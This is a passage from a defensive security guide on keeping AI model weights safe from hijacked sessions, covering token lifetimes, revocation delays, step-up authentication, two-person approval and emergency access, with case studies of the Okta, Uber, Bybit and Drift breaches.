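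**Enrolling an attacker's device** defeats the check without any technical trick. An intruder with a developer's session registers their own laptop, which is healthy and passes attestation. To prevent this, the company should accept only devices it already knows. Apple suggests issuing a certificate only if the device is already on record, for example in Apple Business, and the enrolment belongs to a logged-in user. For personal devices under its User Enrolment scheme, Apple omits the serial number from attestations to protect the owner's privacy. A company can't match such a device to its inventory by serial number, so it shouldn't give the device access to the weight store.

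Each of these failures shows up in records that most companies already have, but often only when someone compares two of them:

| Failure | Records to compare | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | Compliance status and assigned policies | A "compliant" device with no policy, or a grace period that keeps getting longer |
| Partial rollout | Successful logins to each sensitive service and the list of managed devices | Logins with no device identity; in the attestation report, devices marked "Not started" or "Feature isn't supported" |
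| Stale data | Time of login and time of the device's last check-in | A login long after the last check-in; Intune tracks the time limit under "Is active" |
| Lost device | Loss reports, certificate revocations and logins | Any login after the reported loss, or a certificate that is still valid |
| Attacker's device | New enrolments and purchase records | A serial number the company never bought, a second laptop nobody requested, or access to sensitive systems minutes after enrolment |

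Investigators can also look at a suspicious Windows laptop's startup logs, which Microsoft says are in `C:\Windows\Logs\MeasuredBoot`. An intruder with control of the laptop may have changed or deleted them, so the company should compare them with the evidence the attestation service received at the time, if the service kept a copy.

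## Ending sessions early and spotting hijacked ones

A developer's laptop can pass every device check at nine o'clock and install a malicious package at ten. Sessions opened at nine stay active, and if the malware copies their tokens, some of those tokens will also work on the intruder's machine. How much the intruder can do with them depends on how long the sessions last, how soon someone notices the theft, and how quickly each service stops accepting the tokens.

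### Limits on session length

Services usually limit a session with two timers. An idle limit ends the session after a period without activity. An absolute limit ends it a fixed time after login, however busy the user is. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*, a chapter of the same login rules as before, gives figures for three levels of assurance. The current rules replaced the previous edition on August 1, 2025, and set these limits:

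| Level | What the login requires | Absolute limit | Idle limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | One factor is enough | 30 days | None required |
| AAL2 | Two factors | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| AAL3 | Two factors, one of them a private key that cannot leave its hardware | 12 hours | 15 minutes |

The 12-hour figure is a requirement, and the others are recommendations. After an idle timeout at AAL2, a service may let the user back in with just a password or a fingerprint, provided the browser still has the session secret. At AAL3, the user must repeat the full login. AAL3 is a sensible choice for any laboratory session that can reach the weight store.

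The idle limit protects a laptop left open on a desk. It does little against replay, because the intruder's own requests reset the timer. The absolute limit eventually stops replay. If an intruder copies a cookie at a random moment in a 12-hour session, the cookie has six hours left on average, and under a 30-day limit it has fifteen days. NIST lets companies set longer limits for device-bound sessions, where a copied cookie is less useful, but even those sessions must end at some point.

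The service has to keep both timers on its own server, because a cookie's expiry date is only an instruction to the browser to delete the cookie, and a thief's software can ignore it. Single sign-on needs another check, because the identity provider can silently renew a session that has just expired. The identity provider can include the time of the last real login in its signed statement, and the repository can refuse any statement based on a login more than, say, 12 hours old.

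For command-line tools, Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that access tokens last no more than an hour. They also recommend that a refresh token in a person's session expire no later than the session does. NIST took comments on their draft until January 30, 2026.

Many login services also rotate refresh tokens, which means that each one works only once:

1. The developer's tool presents refresh token R1 and receives a new access token and a new refresh token, R2.
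2. The login service marks R1 as used.
3. If anyone presents R1 again, there are probably two copies of it, so the service cancels R2 and everything else that came from R1.

The second use of R1 triggers the cancellation, whether it comes from the thief or the developer. Both lose access, and only the developer can log in again. If the thief uses R1 first, however, the theft goes undetected until the developer's tool tries to use it. If malware copies R1 on a Friday evening and the laptop stays closed until Monday, the thief can keep renewing access all weekend. Lost network replies also cause false alarms, because a tool that never received R2 will try R1 again. Some services therefore accept R1 again for a few seconds after its first use.

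### Stolen tokens in an August 2026 dump

Okta's study of stolen login data gives a rough idea of how long tokens outlast a theft. The data came from a free batch that appeared on a Telegram channel on August 2, 2026, with one folder for each of 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta counted the login tokens for each provider and checked how many had not reached their expiry date by that day:

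| Provider | Tokens found | Unexpired | Share unexpired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 94% |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 73% |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 71% |
| Cursor (a coding tool) | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 29% |

An unexpired token may still be useless to a thief if the user has logged out, the provider has revoked the session, or network restrictions or device binding block it. Okta's counts are based on expiry dates, so 94 per cent is best read as an upper limit on the share of those Google tokens that a thief could have used.

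The gap between Google and Anthropic probably reflects how far ahead each company sets its cookies' expiry dates more than how well it protects accounts. Google's figure also mixes personal and company accounts, and Amazon's includes shoppers. Okta has firmer evidence on API keys. A scanning program found 24 that still worked, across four AI services.

Okta has a commercial interest in the subject. The study recommends the company's own Identity Threat Protection, a product that watches sessions after login and can end them across many services. It also says the researchers saw no stolen Okta sessions in the dump. Still, the basic finding doesn't depend on the product. Thieves give away tokens that haven't expired, so a company can't rely on expiry alone.

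### How services warn each other

A company that suspects a hijack wants every service to drop the session at once. Self-contained (stateless) access tokens make this hard because services accept them without contacting the login service. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by testers at the security company ERNW, describes this problem in Microsoft's login system. Disabling an account and revoking its sessions cancels only the refresh tokens. An access token that the intruder already has can keep working for up to 90 minutes, long enough to copy 675 gigabytes at one gigabit per second.

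Engineers have tried several ways around this. Microsoft experimented with shorter token lifetimes and found that they made applications less reliable without removing the risk. A service could ask the login service about the token on every request, but Microsoft considers that too expensive at its scale. An internet draft proposed publishing a list of revoked tokens for services to check periodically, but the draft expired. Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest that providers consider two newer drafts, Token Status List and Global Token Revocation.

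The other approach is for the login service to send out a warning. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard way to do this, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the warnings that concern sessions. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains both, announced their final versions on September 16, 2025. A typical warning travels like this:

1. The identity provider decides that a developer's session is no longer safe.
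2. It sends a "session revoked" event to the services that subscribe to its warnings, or holds the event until they next ask for news.
3. Each service acknowledges the event, and the identity provider keeps resending it until that happens.
4. The service decides what to do, which may be to end the session.

Tulshibagwale (2023), who co-wrote the profile, writes that resending guarantees delivery. Delivery can still be slow, since a service that is down for an hour gets the warning an hour late. Resending also doesn't settle step four, because *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) describes events that receivers "can" use to reduce access, which leaves the decision to the receiver. A further document, meant to make different companies' products work together, is still unfinished. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed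 OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the working group decided in September to revise it and restart the review.

#### Measured delays at Microsoft

Microsoft's version, continuous access evaluation, has the best public measurements. If an administrator revokes a user's sessions, Entra ID notifies services such as Exchange, Microsoft's email service. Exchange then rejects the user's next request even though the token hasn't expired, and the user's software must return to Entra ID, which requires a new login. An intruder who has only the access token can't complete that login.

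The ERNW testers triggered each documented event three times on four services and sent a request every ten seconds until the service refused. Three runs are too few for precise figures, as they acknowledge, but the differences are large. The last row below comes from Microsoft's documentation, which also warns that revocation events can take up to 15 minutes:

| What happens | Time until access stops |
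|---|---|
| A request arrives from a forbidden network address | Immediate in every test |
| An administrator revokes sessions: SharePoint and Teams | Mostly 10 to 40 seconds |
| An administrator revokes sessions: Exchange | Up to 5 minutes |
| Microsoft's risk service rates a user as high-risk | Often 2 to 5 minutes |
| Any of these events, at a service without continuous access evaluation | When the token expires, up to 90 minutes |
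| An administrator changes a group's members or an access policy | Up to a day, or two hours for some policy changes |

The delay in the last row is easy to overlook in an emergency. Someone who removes a hijacked account from the group that can read checkpoints may think its access has ended, but some services could keep using the old membership until the next day. Microsoft advises also revoking the user's sessions.

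Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. Insinuator reports that only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens the testers could inspect supported continuous access evaluation. Azure Storage and Azure Key Vault, where a laboratory on Microsoft's cloud might well keep its weights and encryption keys, showed no sign of supporting it. Azure DevOps, which hosts code repositories, does. Wong (2025), a Microsoft product manager, announced that support in August 2025 and expected every customer to have it by mid-December. Such a laboratory could therefore cut an intruder off from its code within minutes, while the intruder could still use a stolen token to open its weight files for more than an hour.

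An intruder can also avoid the mechanism, because the user's software chooses whether to request a token that responds to warnings. A thief with a copied refresh token can request an ordinary token instead. Device-bound refresh tokens prevent this, which is why Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) treats the two protections as complementary.

The tokens that do respond to warnings can last up to 28 hours, because Microsoft expects a warning to end them sooner if something goes wrong. This safeguard works only if somebody notices the theft. In the ERNW sample, 7 of the 33 services issued these longer tokens. Administrators can bring the lifetime back to 60 to 90 minutes by setting the sign-in frequency to any value.

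Because network address rules take effect immediately, a laboratory whose staff all connect through a few known addresses could benefit from accepting sessions only from those addresses. A stolen token replayed from anywhere else would fail on its first request, even if nobody had detected the theft, but only at services that enforce such rules themselves. The laboratory has to list the addresses explicitly, because Microsoft doesn't enforce country-based rules in the same way. The rule doesn't stop malware on the developer's own laptop.

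### Signs that someone else is using a session

A change of device or network is the most direct sign of replay. If a session began on a company MacBook in London and its next request comes from a Windows machine in another country, that is good reason to require a new login. Okta's session product rechecks its rules whenever the network address or device changes. Okta also offers a simpler check for administrators, which requires a new login if the session moves to a different network operator. Developers set off this kind of check when they leave the office and connect through a phone, and thieves can avoid it by renting a proxy on the original operator's network.

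An attacker on an employee's device and a dishonest employee both connect from the expected laptop, so unusual access is a better sign of either than the device used to connect. A company can look for a developer who suddenly downloads thirty repositories, reads signing keys for the first time or creates an API key at three in the morning. This requires logs that link each session to what the account did at every service, as Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend. Unusual access is difficult to judge among AI researchers because their habits are irregular. Someone who joins a new project may open more unfamiliar files in a day than an intruder trying to avoid notice would.

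Decoy credentials can reveal an intruder without the company having to define normal behavior. The company creates an API key that grants no access, leaves it where an infostealer would search, such as a configuration file on each laptop, and raises an alarm if anyone uses it. If every laptop has a different key, the alarm also shows which laptop it was stolen from. No developer has a reason to use the key, so false alarms should be rare, although the company's own scanning tools may set one off by testing whether the key works. A decoy catches only intruders who try it, so it would miss someone who steals a browser cookie and goes straight to the repository.

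#### 40 false alarms a day

Even a detector that is nearly always right can produce mostly false alarms, because hijacks are so rare. Suppose the 400 people who can submit jobs in the invented laboratory each generate 100 session events a day, such as logins, token renewals and downloads. A detector checks all 40,000 events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them:

40,000 × 0.001 = 40 false alarms a day

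40 × 365 = 14,600 false alarms a year

If the laboratory suffers one real hijack in that year and the detector flags it once, the chance that any given alarm is real is

1 / (14,600 + 1) ≈ 0.007%

At 15 minutes each, the alarms would take ten hours of work a day. An analyst who has closed several thousand of them as harmless may well close the real one too. To limit false alarms to one a week, the detector could wrongly flag only one event in 280,000.

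Requiring two signs together reduces false alarms. If a second check wrongly confirms 1 per cent of them, 146 a year remain, which a small team can investigate properly. This figure depends on the two checks failing independently, and they often don't. For example, a developer at a conference has a new network, a new time zone and unusual working hours all at once.

The company can also reduce the work each false alarm creates by having the service ask the user to log in again before it involves an analyst. Forty of these requests a day among 400 people would mean one per person every ten days on average. A new login stops an attacker who is replaying a stolen session, but not malware on the laptop, which can wait for the developer to log in. It makes sense to save the analysts for alarms that a new login can't resolve and for those triggered by decoys.

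### How Okta missed an intruder in 2023

Okta's breach in autumn 2023 shows how detection can fail even when a company is already investigating. Okta's customers sometimes send its support staff HAR files, which are recordings of browser traffic that can contain live session tokens. In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, Okta's security chief, Bradbury (2023), reports that an intruder got into the support system with a service account's password. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and the password had ended up in that Google account. Bradbury thinks the intruder most likely got it by compromising the account or one of the employee's own devices.

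The intruder accessed files from 134 customers and used tokens in them to hijack sessions at five:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 28 | The intruder's access begins |
| September 29 | 1Password, a password manager company, reports suspicious activity, and Okta suspects malware or phishing at 1Password |
| October 2 | BeyondTrust, a security company, also reports suspicious activity |
| October 12 | A third customer does the same |
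| October 13 | BeyondTrust gives Okta a network address that the intruder used |
| October 16 | Okta searches for the address and finds the service account |
| October 17 | Okta disables the account and revokes the tokens in the files it knows about |
| October 18 | The intruder uses a stolen token at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company; Okta discovers a gap in its logs |
| October 19 | Okta finds more downloaded files and revokes their tokens |

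Okta's investigators missed evidence of an intruder's downloads in the company's logs for 14 days. When someone opens a file from within a support case, the system records one type of event. The intruder had used a separate Files tab, which produces a different type of event with a different record number. The investigators had started from the support cases and checked the events linked to them, so they didn't see the downloads. They found them by searching for the intruder's network address, which appeared in both types of event.

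The delay also led 1Password to suspect the wrong person. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 1Password had been assured that nobody had broken into Okta, so it focused on its own employee who had uploaded the file.

Shorter sessions would have done little to protect BeyondTrust. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the intruder tried to use BeyondTrust's token within 30 minutes of the upload. A policy BeyondTrust had added blocked the administration console but not Okta's API, which the intruder used to create a new account. BeyondTrust's security team noticed the account and quickly disabled it.

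The attack on Cloudflare came a day after Okta started revoking tokens. Okta's logs were missing the intruder's final hours, so the token used against Cloudflare was probably in one of the files Okta found only on October 19. Okta could have revoked the tokens in every file the service account could open, without waiting for proof of a download. At worst, some customers would have had to log in again. Cloudflare detected the intruder itself, more than 24 hours before Okta notified it.

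Okta corrected its account of the damage later in November. Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* explains that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system, apart from customers in two US government environments, whose support system was separate. The investigators had missed this because they recreated the intruder's report with its usual filters on, which gave a shorter list. They realised the mistake when they noticed that the file in their security records was larger than theirs. Okta then made the AAL3 limits, 12 hours in total and 15 minutes of inactivity, the default for sessions in its administration console.

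### Removing the intruder

Once a company has good reason to suspect a hijack, it can follow much the same order as OpenAI did after the TanStack attack:

1. Isolate the laptop from the network, but leave it switched on so that investigators can examine its memory.
2. Revoke the user's sessions and refresh tokens at the identity provider, then end the separate sessions at each important service.
3. Replace every credential that the laptop or the account could read.
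4. Restrict deployment, so that a malicious change can't pass from the repository through the build system to the cluster.
5. Look for new ways in that the intruder may have created.

Isolating the laptop should come first even if the only evidence is a replayed cookie, because the cookie most likely came from the laptop. Steps three and four can run in parallel. Pausing deployments takes minutes, while replacing credentials can take days.

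Some investigators prefer to watch an intruder before cutting access, because ending one session warns the intruder to switch to another, and watching shows how far the access extends. Waiting can be right when the data at risk is replaceable. If the intruder can reach model weights, the company should cut access first, even though it may learn less.

Many companies respond to a suspected account takeover by resetting the password. That stops someone who knows the old password from logging in again, but an intruder with a hijacked session may never have needed the password:

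| What the intruder has | Does a new password remove it? | What does |
|---|---|---|
| A copied session cookie | Only if the service ends sessions when the password changes | Ending the session at that service |
| A self-contained access token | Often not before it expires | Blocking the account at the service itself, or waiting for expiry |
| A refresh token | Depends on the login service | Revoking it |
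| An API key or SSH key created during the session | No | Deleting it |
| A new account, or an extra security key on the old one | No | Checking every account and security key added since the break-in |
| Malware on the laptop | No, and it can record the new password | Isolating and rebuilding the laptop |
| A job running on the cluster | No | Cancelling the job |

Cluster jobs are easy to forget when a company ends all of a developer's sessions. A job the developer submitted can keep reading checkpoints through its service account long afterward. Coding agents with their own connection to the repository need the same attention.

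The search for new accounts, keys and jobs should go back to the earliest plausible date of the break-in. At CircleCI, the malware reached the engineer's laptop 13 days before the investigation began, so a search that went back only to the customer's warning would have missed everything the intruder did.

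## Asking again, or asking a second person, before sensitive actions

A terabyte of model weights takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second, while CircleCI and Okta each took many days to find their intruders. A company therefore can't count on ending a hijacked session in time, but it can require an extra check before the few actions that would do the most damage. The check can be re-verification, where a logged-in user proves their identity again (many products call this step-up authentication), or two-person approval.

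For an AI laboratory, the list of actions might look like this (the checks are a judgement):

| Action | What an intruder gains | Reasonable check |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or copying weights | A copy the company can't recall | Re-verification to read; a second person before a copy leaves the store |
| Exporting other data in bulk | Code and training techniques | Re-verification above a set size |
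| Changing permissions, including those of service accounts | A new access path | A second person, if the change lets anyone new reach the weights |
| Adding a login device, security key or API key | Access that outlasts the session | Re-verification with a key already on the account |
| Changing the approval rules or the list of approvers | A way around all the other checks | A second person and a waiting period |

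The last row is easy to forget. If one administrator can switch off two-person approval, an intruder needs only that administrator's session.

The system that manages company laptops also belongs on the list, because it can run a script on all of them at once. In March 2026, an attack hit the Microsoft systems of Stryker, a US medical technology firm. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, then urged organisations to tighten their settings in Microsoft Intune and similar products. It recommended requiring approval from a second administrative account before anyone wipes devices or changes scripts, applications or administrators' roles. One person could control both accounts, though. An intruder who can create administrator accounts could approve their own requests, so creating one should need approval too.

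Training jobs read checkpoints all day without human help, so the check has to happen when somebody changes which jobs can read which checkpoints.

### A fresh login for one request

Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, set out a standard way for a service to demand a newer or stronger login. The standard's number is RFC 9470. If a developer's tool asks the weight store for a checkpoint, the exchange goes like this:

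1. The tool sends its request with an access token.
2. The store finds that the login behind the token is too old or too weak. It refuses with the error `insufficient_user_authentication` and states what it needs. `acr_values` lists the acceptable kinds of login, and `max_age` gives the longest acceptable time since the user last responded to a login prompt, in seconds.
3. The tool opens the login service in the browser and passes on these requirements.
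4. The developer taps a hardware security key. The login service issues a new token that records the kind of login (`acr`) and its time (`auth_time`).
5. The tool repeats the request with the new token.
6. The store checks both values and releases the checkpoint.

With `max_age` set to 300, the store accepts a token only if

current time − `auth_time` ≤ 300 seconds

Re-verification is a strong defence against replay because renewing an access token doesn't change `auth_time`. A thief with a copied refresh token may be able to get new access tokens all weekend, but they will all carry Friday's login time, and the thief doesn't have the security key needed to log in again.

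The standard leaves each service to decide when to ask. Bertocci and Campbell warn that a service which demands stronger logins from only some users may reveal which users are worth phishing. A laboratory can avoid this by requiring stronger logins for particular actions, regardless of who performs them.

### What the tap approves

RFC 9470 covers how and when someone logged in, not what they want to do. Suppose a developer taps the key at 10:00 to read one checkpoint. Malware on the laptop can take the new token and request a different checkpoint at 10:02, and the store will accept the request because the login is only two minutes old.

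One of the standard's examples sets `max_age` to five seconds. That gives malware less time to act after each login, but it needs only a fraction of a second, and the developer would have to tap the key for almost every request.

A better approach is to make the signature cover the action. The service stores the exact request and has the security key sign a challenge computed from it:

*c* = *H*(request ‖ *n*)

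*H* and ‖ mean the same as in the formula for startup measurements, and *n* is a random number that the service uses only once. When the signature arrives, the service carries out only the stored request. Malware can't reuse the signature to copy another checkpoint or send the same one elsewhere.

Malware can still change the request before it reaches the service. The developer clicks "read", but the malware submits "export" while the laptop's screen still shows "read". Most security keys have no screen, so the developer can't see the change, and tapping the key produces a valid signature for the export.

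Thieves have used this trick on cryptocurrency companies, which often require several people to sign a large transfer. These cases are relevant to an AI laboratory because it might adopt a similar approval rule, and because the losses, like the copying of a weight file, were hard to reverse. Radiant Capital lost more than $50 million in October 2024. According to DSHR's Blog (2025), which quotes the company's report, several developers reviewed each transaction, and each needed at least three signatures. The Record's *North Korean hackers behind $50 million crypto heist of Radiant Capital* describes how malware on the developers' machines showed them harmless transactions while they signed malicious ones.

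NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack* reports that attackers put malicious code into the web interface where signers at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, reviewed transfers. The attackers therefore didn't have to alter each signer's screen separately. At least three signers approved what looked like a routine internal transfer, which gave the attackers control of the wallet. An analyst in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says the signers hadn't checked the full details on their hardware devices.

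More signers wouldn't have helped if they had all used the same false page. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends recomputing the transaction's hash on a separate, secure workstation and comparing it byte by byte with the one on the signing device. That is reasonable for a billion-dollar transfer, but few people would keep doing it several times a day. A laboratory could have the second device show a plain sentence instead, such as "Copy checkpoint 41 (1.2 TB) to the evaluation cluster", as long as that device gets the request directly from the weight store.

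Google's book on secure systems describes a phone-based version called three-factor authorization. An employee can start a sensitive action only from a managed desktop. The service then waits for a signed confirmation that the same employee has accepted the request on a locked-down phone. Google finds phones easier to harden than workstations, partly because people tolerate tighter restrictions on them. An intruder would have to control both the computer and the phone, or persuade the employee to accept a request that the phone displays correctly.

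### Permissions that expire

A researcher who reads checkpoints for two hours a week doesn't need permission to read them the rest of the time. With temporary privileges, the researcher is eligible for the permission but must activate it to use it, and loses it after a set time. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) describes Microsoft's version, Privileged Identity Management, which can require a second factor, a written reason or someone else's approval at activation, and can notify others of the activation.

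An intruder who replays the researcher's token at a random moment would find the permission active about 1 per cent of the time (2 hours out of 168). But the intruder could also try to activate it. Microsoft's *Configure PIM for Groups settings* warns that the option to require a second factor may not produce a prompt if the user has already supplied one earlier in the session. An intruder using a hijacked session may therefore be able to activate the permission without supplying a second factor. To force a new prompt, an administrator has to use a different option, which links the activation to a Conditional Access rule. Compass Security's testers commonly find weak settings in this product.

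Even when the rule requires a new login "every time", Entra ID doesn't prompt again within about five minutes of the last one. This gap is acceptable against a thief replaying a stolen token, who would have to act just after a genuine login, but malware on the laptop can wait for a login and then act.

The length of each activation also matters. Microsoft allows one to 24 hours for groups, but someone who renews a 24-hour permission every morning effectively has permanent access. The map of who can reach the weights should still include anyone who can activate a permission without someone else's approval.

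Google recommends temporary access particularly where a company has no finer control over individual actions. Temporary access also leaves a clear record of who held which permission and when, which helps investigators work out what a hijacked account could have read.

### A second person

Re-verification doesn't stop a dishonest employee such as Linwei Ding, who could have tapped his own security key. With two-person approval, such an employee needs an accomplice or a careless colleague, and an outsider has to take over a second person's access or trick that person into approving.

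The approver should know exactly what will happen. If a researcher asks for administrator rights for an afternoon, the approver has to guess what the researcher will do with them. Google notes that approvers can be much more confident about a request for one narrow operation. For a copy of model weights, the process could be:

1. The researcher requests the copy on a managed laptop and confirms the details on a phone.
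2. The weight store fixes the request, so that any later change makes it a new one.
3. The store sends it to an approver's separate device. The approver doesn't rely on a link or screenshot from the researcher.
4. The approver checks the checkpoint, size, destination and reason, and signs.
5. The store makes that copy once, or discards the approval after 30 minutes.

#### Twenty people or five

Suppose each authorised person's device has a 2 per cent chance of compromise in a year, independently of the others. With *n* authorised people:

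P(at least one) = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

P(at least two) = 1 − 0.98ⁿ − *n* × 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹

| Authorised people | At least one compromised device | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 6% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.4% |

If any one of 20 people can copy the weights alone, there is a one-in-three chance each year that an intruder gets a device that can be used to copy them. If only five people have access and two of them must approve each copy, the intruder needs two devices, and the yearly chance of getting them falls to one in 260. Two-person approval alone would leave the risk at 6 per cent, and only reducing the group to five would leave it at 10 per cent.

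The 2 per cent is an assumption, and the last column slightly overstates the risk of two compromised devices because the compromises would have to overlap in time. But the column leaves out an intruder who controls one device and asks an honest colleague for approval. If the colleague wrongly approves one such request in ten, that adds a risk of about 1 per cent a year (10% × 10%), more than twice the risk of two compromised devices. In that case, the approver's attention matters more than any further hardening of the laptops.

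#### One package, many laptops

Devices in the same company don't get compromised independently. The poisoned TanStack package reached two employee devices at OpenAI, so a single cause produced the case of "at least two" compromised devices. At Radiant, someone posing as a former contractor sent a developer a malicious file. SecurityWeek reports that the developer passed it to colleagues for feedback, which infected several machines.

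To see how much this changes the numbers, add a 1 per cent yearly chance that one package infects every authorised person's laptop. For the group of five, the chance of at least two compromised devices becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0038 ≈ 1.4%

which is more than three times the earlier figure. Nearly three-quarters of that risk now comes from the shared package. Cutting the group from five people to two would still leave it above 1 per cent.

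Google recognises this weakness in its own approval system, because the people involved all use the same centrally managed workstations. The classic remedy is an administration workstation for everyone with sensitive access, but Google found this expensive and difficult to sustain once management's attention moved elsewhere. A laboratory may find it easier to maintain five of them than several hundred. Google's alternative is to have the requester confirm on a phone and the second person approve on an ordinary web page:

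| Threat | Requester confirms on a phone | Second person approves on a laptop | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dishonest employee | Not stopped | Stopped, if the approver is careful | Stopped, if the approver is careful |
| Malware on the requester's laptop | Stopped, if the requester reads the phone | Stopped, if the approver is careful | Stopped, unless both are careless |
| Malware on most laptops | Stopped, if the requester reads the phone | Not stopped | Stopped, if the requester reads the phone |
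| Two employees working together | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

Even with both checks, a dishonest employee who infects a colleague's laptop could use it to approve their own request. For model weights, it would be worth having the approver confirm on a phone too. Requesters' and approvers' phones should not all get their software from the system that manages the laptops, or whoever controls that system could compromise both the phones and the laptops.

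#### Approvals that never expired

Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, had the same arrangement as the smaller group in the calculation. Any two of the five members of its Security Council could authorise an administrative change. On April 1, 2026, attackers used this rule to take about $285 million. *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (Garcia, 2026) reports that industry experts suspected North Korea.

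BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) concludes that the attackers got two members to sign malicious changes in advance, probably through phishing or misleading requests, without stealing anyone's signing key. Unused signatures on Drift's blockchain normally expire quickly, but the attackers used a durable nonce, a feature intended for things like offline signing that keeps a signature valid indefinitely.

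On March 27, Drift replaced a council member, which cancelled the signatures the attackers had collected. By March 30 they appeared to have new ones. BlockSec suggests the changeover may have helped them, because people expect administrative requests during one. On April 1, the attackers waited for a legitimate test withdrawal, and about a minute later they took control with two transactions. They then loosened the withdrawal limits and emptied the accounts in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

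BlockSec, which sells security services, published its analysis two days after the theft, before Drift had released a full report. Its account of how the attackers misled the two signers is the least certain part. Public transaction records support the rest much more firmly, including its finding that Drift had set no delay between approval and execution.

Both safeguards that Drift lacked are easy to specify for a weight store. Approvals to copy the weights can expire within an hour. Changes to the approval rules can wait 24 hours while the store notifies every approver, any of whom can cancel them. The delay should apply only to changes that widen access, because a company that suspects a hijack has to be able to remove someone's permission at once.

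### When people approve without reading

The main argument against these extra checks is that people who see many prompts stop reading them. Microsoft warns that users who get used to entering their credentials without thinking may also enter them into a malicious prompt. By default, Entra ID lets users go 90 days without signing in again. That is a long time for anyone who can access model weights, though a sensible company would set a shorter limit for them.

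The best-known case is Uber's in September 2022. Uber's *Security update* (2022) says the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password after malware infected the contractor's personal device. The attacker tried to log in repeatedly, each time sending the contractor an approval request, which the contractor refused at first but eventually accepted. The attacker then got into several employees' accounts, gained wider permissions in tools including Slack and G-Suite, and downloaded some internal messages. Uber found no sign that the attacker had changed its code or reached the systems behind its apps.

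Dark Reading adds that the attacker contacted the contractor on WhatsApp, posed as technical support and told them to accept the request, so the case is evidence about deception as much as fatigue. It also involved a login, not a sensitive action inside a session. A hardware security key would have stopped this attack because the attacker couldn't have tapped the contractor's key remotely.

Developers can still approve requests out of habit when they use a security key. A developer who taps a key 20 times a day, 230 days a year, does so 4,600 times and is unlikely to notice one more tap prompted by malware. If the company asks only before someone copies model weights or changes permissions, the same developer may see 50 requests a year, each naming a specific action. A request to export a checkpoint would then stand out to a developer who hadn't started an export.

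Prompting people less often gives someone with a stolen session more time if prompts are the only protection. Frequent checks should be automatic, since people get tired of answering prompts. A laptop can prove possession of its device key every ten minutes without involving anyone, and services can check network addresses on every request.

Microsoft gives similar advice. Since a public preview of the feature, companies have been able to require a new login for any resource that Conditional Access covers, even during an SSO session. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft introduces new Entra ID feature requiring reauthentication every time*, Microsoft tells administrators to limit how many applications use the strictest setting, to avoid "MFA fatigue".

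Refusals deserve as much attention as approvals. Each login request that Uber's contractor refused was a sign that somebody else probably had the password. A system could stop sending requests after the second refusal and alert the security team. At Uber, the security team would then have made the decision instead of a tired contractor.

Approvers face social pressure too. Google's book points out that an approval system has little value if people can't say no, and that an engineer may not feel able to reject a strange request from a manager, or from a senior colleague standing beside the desk. It suggests letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or independently auditing a share of approvals.

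### Emergency access

Small groups of approvers are hard to reach at night. If one of five authorised people needs approval at 3 a.m. and each of the others has an even chance of answering, there is a 1 in 16 chance that nobody does. The approval system can also break. A faulty update to the access rules could lock everyone out, including the people who would normally fix the rules.

Companies therefore keep an emergency route that bypasses the normal checks, often called breakglass access after the glass on a fire alarm. Google gives four rules for it:

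- Only a very small group can use it, generally the engineers responsible for keeping the service running.
- If it bypasses the company's device and identity checks, it works only from specific rooms with extra physical security.
- The company closely monitors every use.
- The responsible teams test it regularly.

Under the second rule, an intruder with a hijacked session can't use emergency access without also getting into the room. Google admits that this is an odd return to trusting a location, but the lock on the door replaces the checks that have failed.

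For a laboratory, the more important decision is what the emergency route lets people do. An outage may require someone to restart the scheduler, restore a permission or repair the identity provider within minutes, but it's hard to think of one that requires copying weights out of the company that quickly. The emergency route can therefore let staff restore the normal approval system while weight exports stay blocked until that system works again. The separation is incomplete, because someone who can repair the access rules may also be able to change them to allow exports. Any extra access granted during the emergency should expire automatically when it ends.

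Emergency access is hard to review because a log may show that an engineer opened an administrator session without showing what the engineer did there. Google warns that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many tools that record commands, and it prefers emergency tools that perform one defined operation and log it. Teammates review each use, often at a weekly meeting, because they know whether the work made sense. A central security team looks for patterns across teams that no single team would notice. If the same emergency keeps coming up, the company probably lacks an ordinary tool for a routine job, and building one will remove a reason to use emergency access.

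## Protecting training clusters and weight stores from a valid login

Suppose the earlier controls have all failed. An intruder is working through a researcher's live session on the researcher's own laptop, which passes its device checks, and the researcher has just tapped a security key. The cluster receives what looks like an ordinary request to run a job. The intruder can now do whatever the company lets that researcher do, so the company has to let researchers do their work without letting any one of them copy the weights. The same limits apply to a dishonest employee.

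The invented laboratory is still exposed to hijacked sessions after the repair to its service account. Only the 30 authorised readers can now run jobs under the account that opens checkpoints, but that account can open every checkpoint. An intruder who hijacked any of their sessions could submit a job that reads all the checkpoints and sends them to an outside server.

### Giving each job its own identity

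A shared service account gives every job all the permissions that any of the jobs needs. The scheduler can instead create an identity for each job:

1. The researcher submits a program and names the checkpoint it needs.
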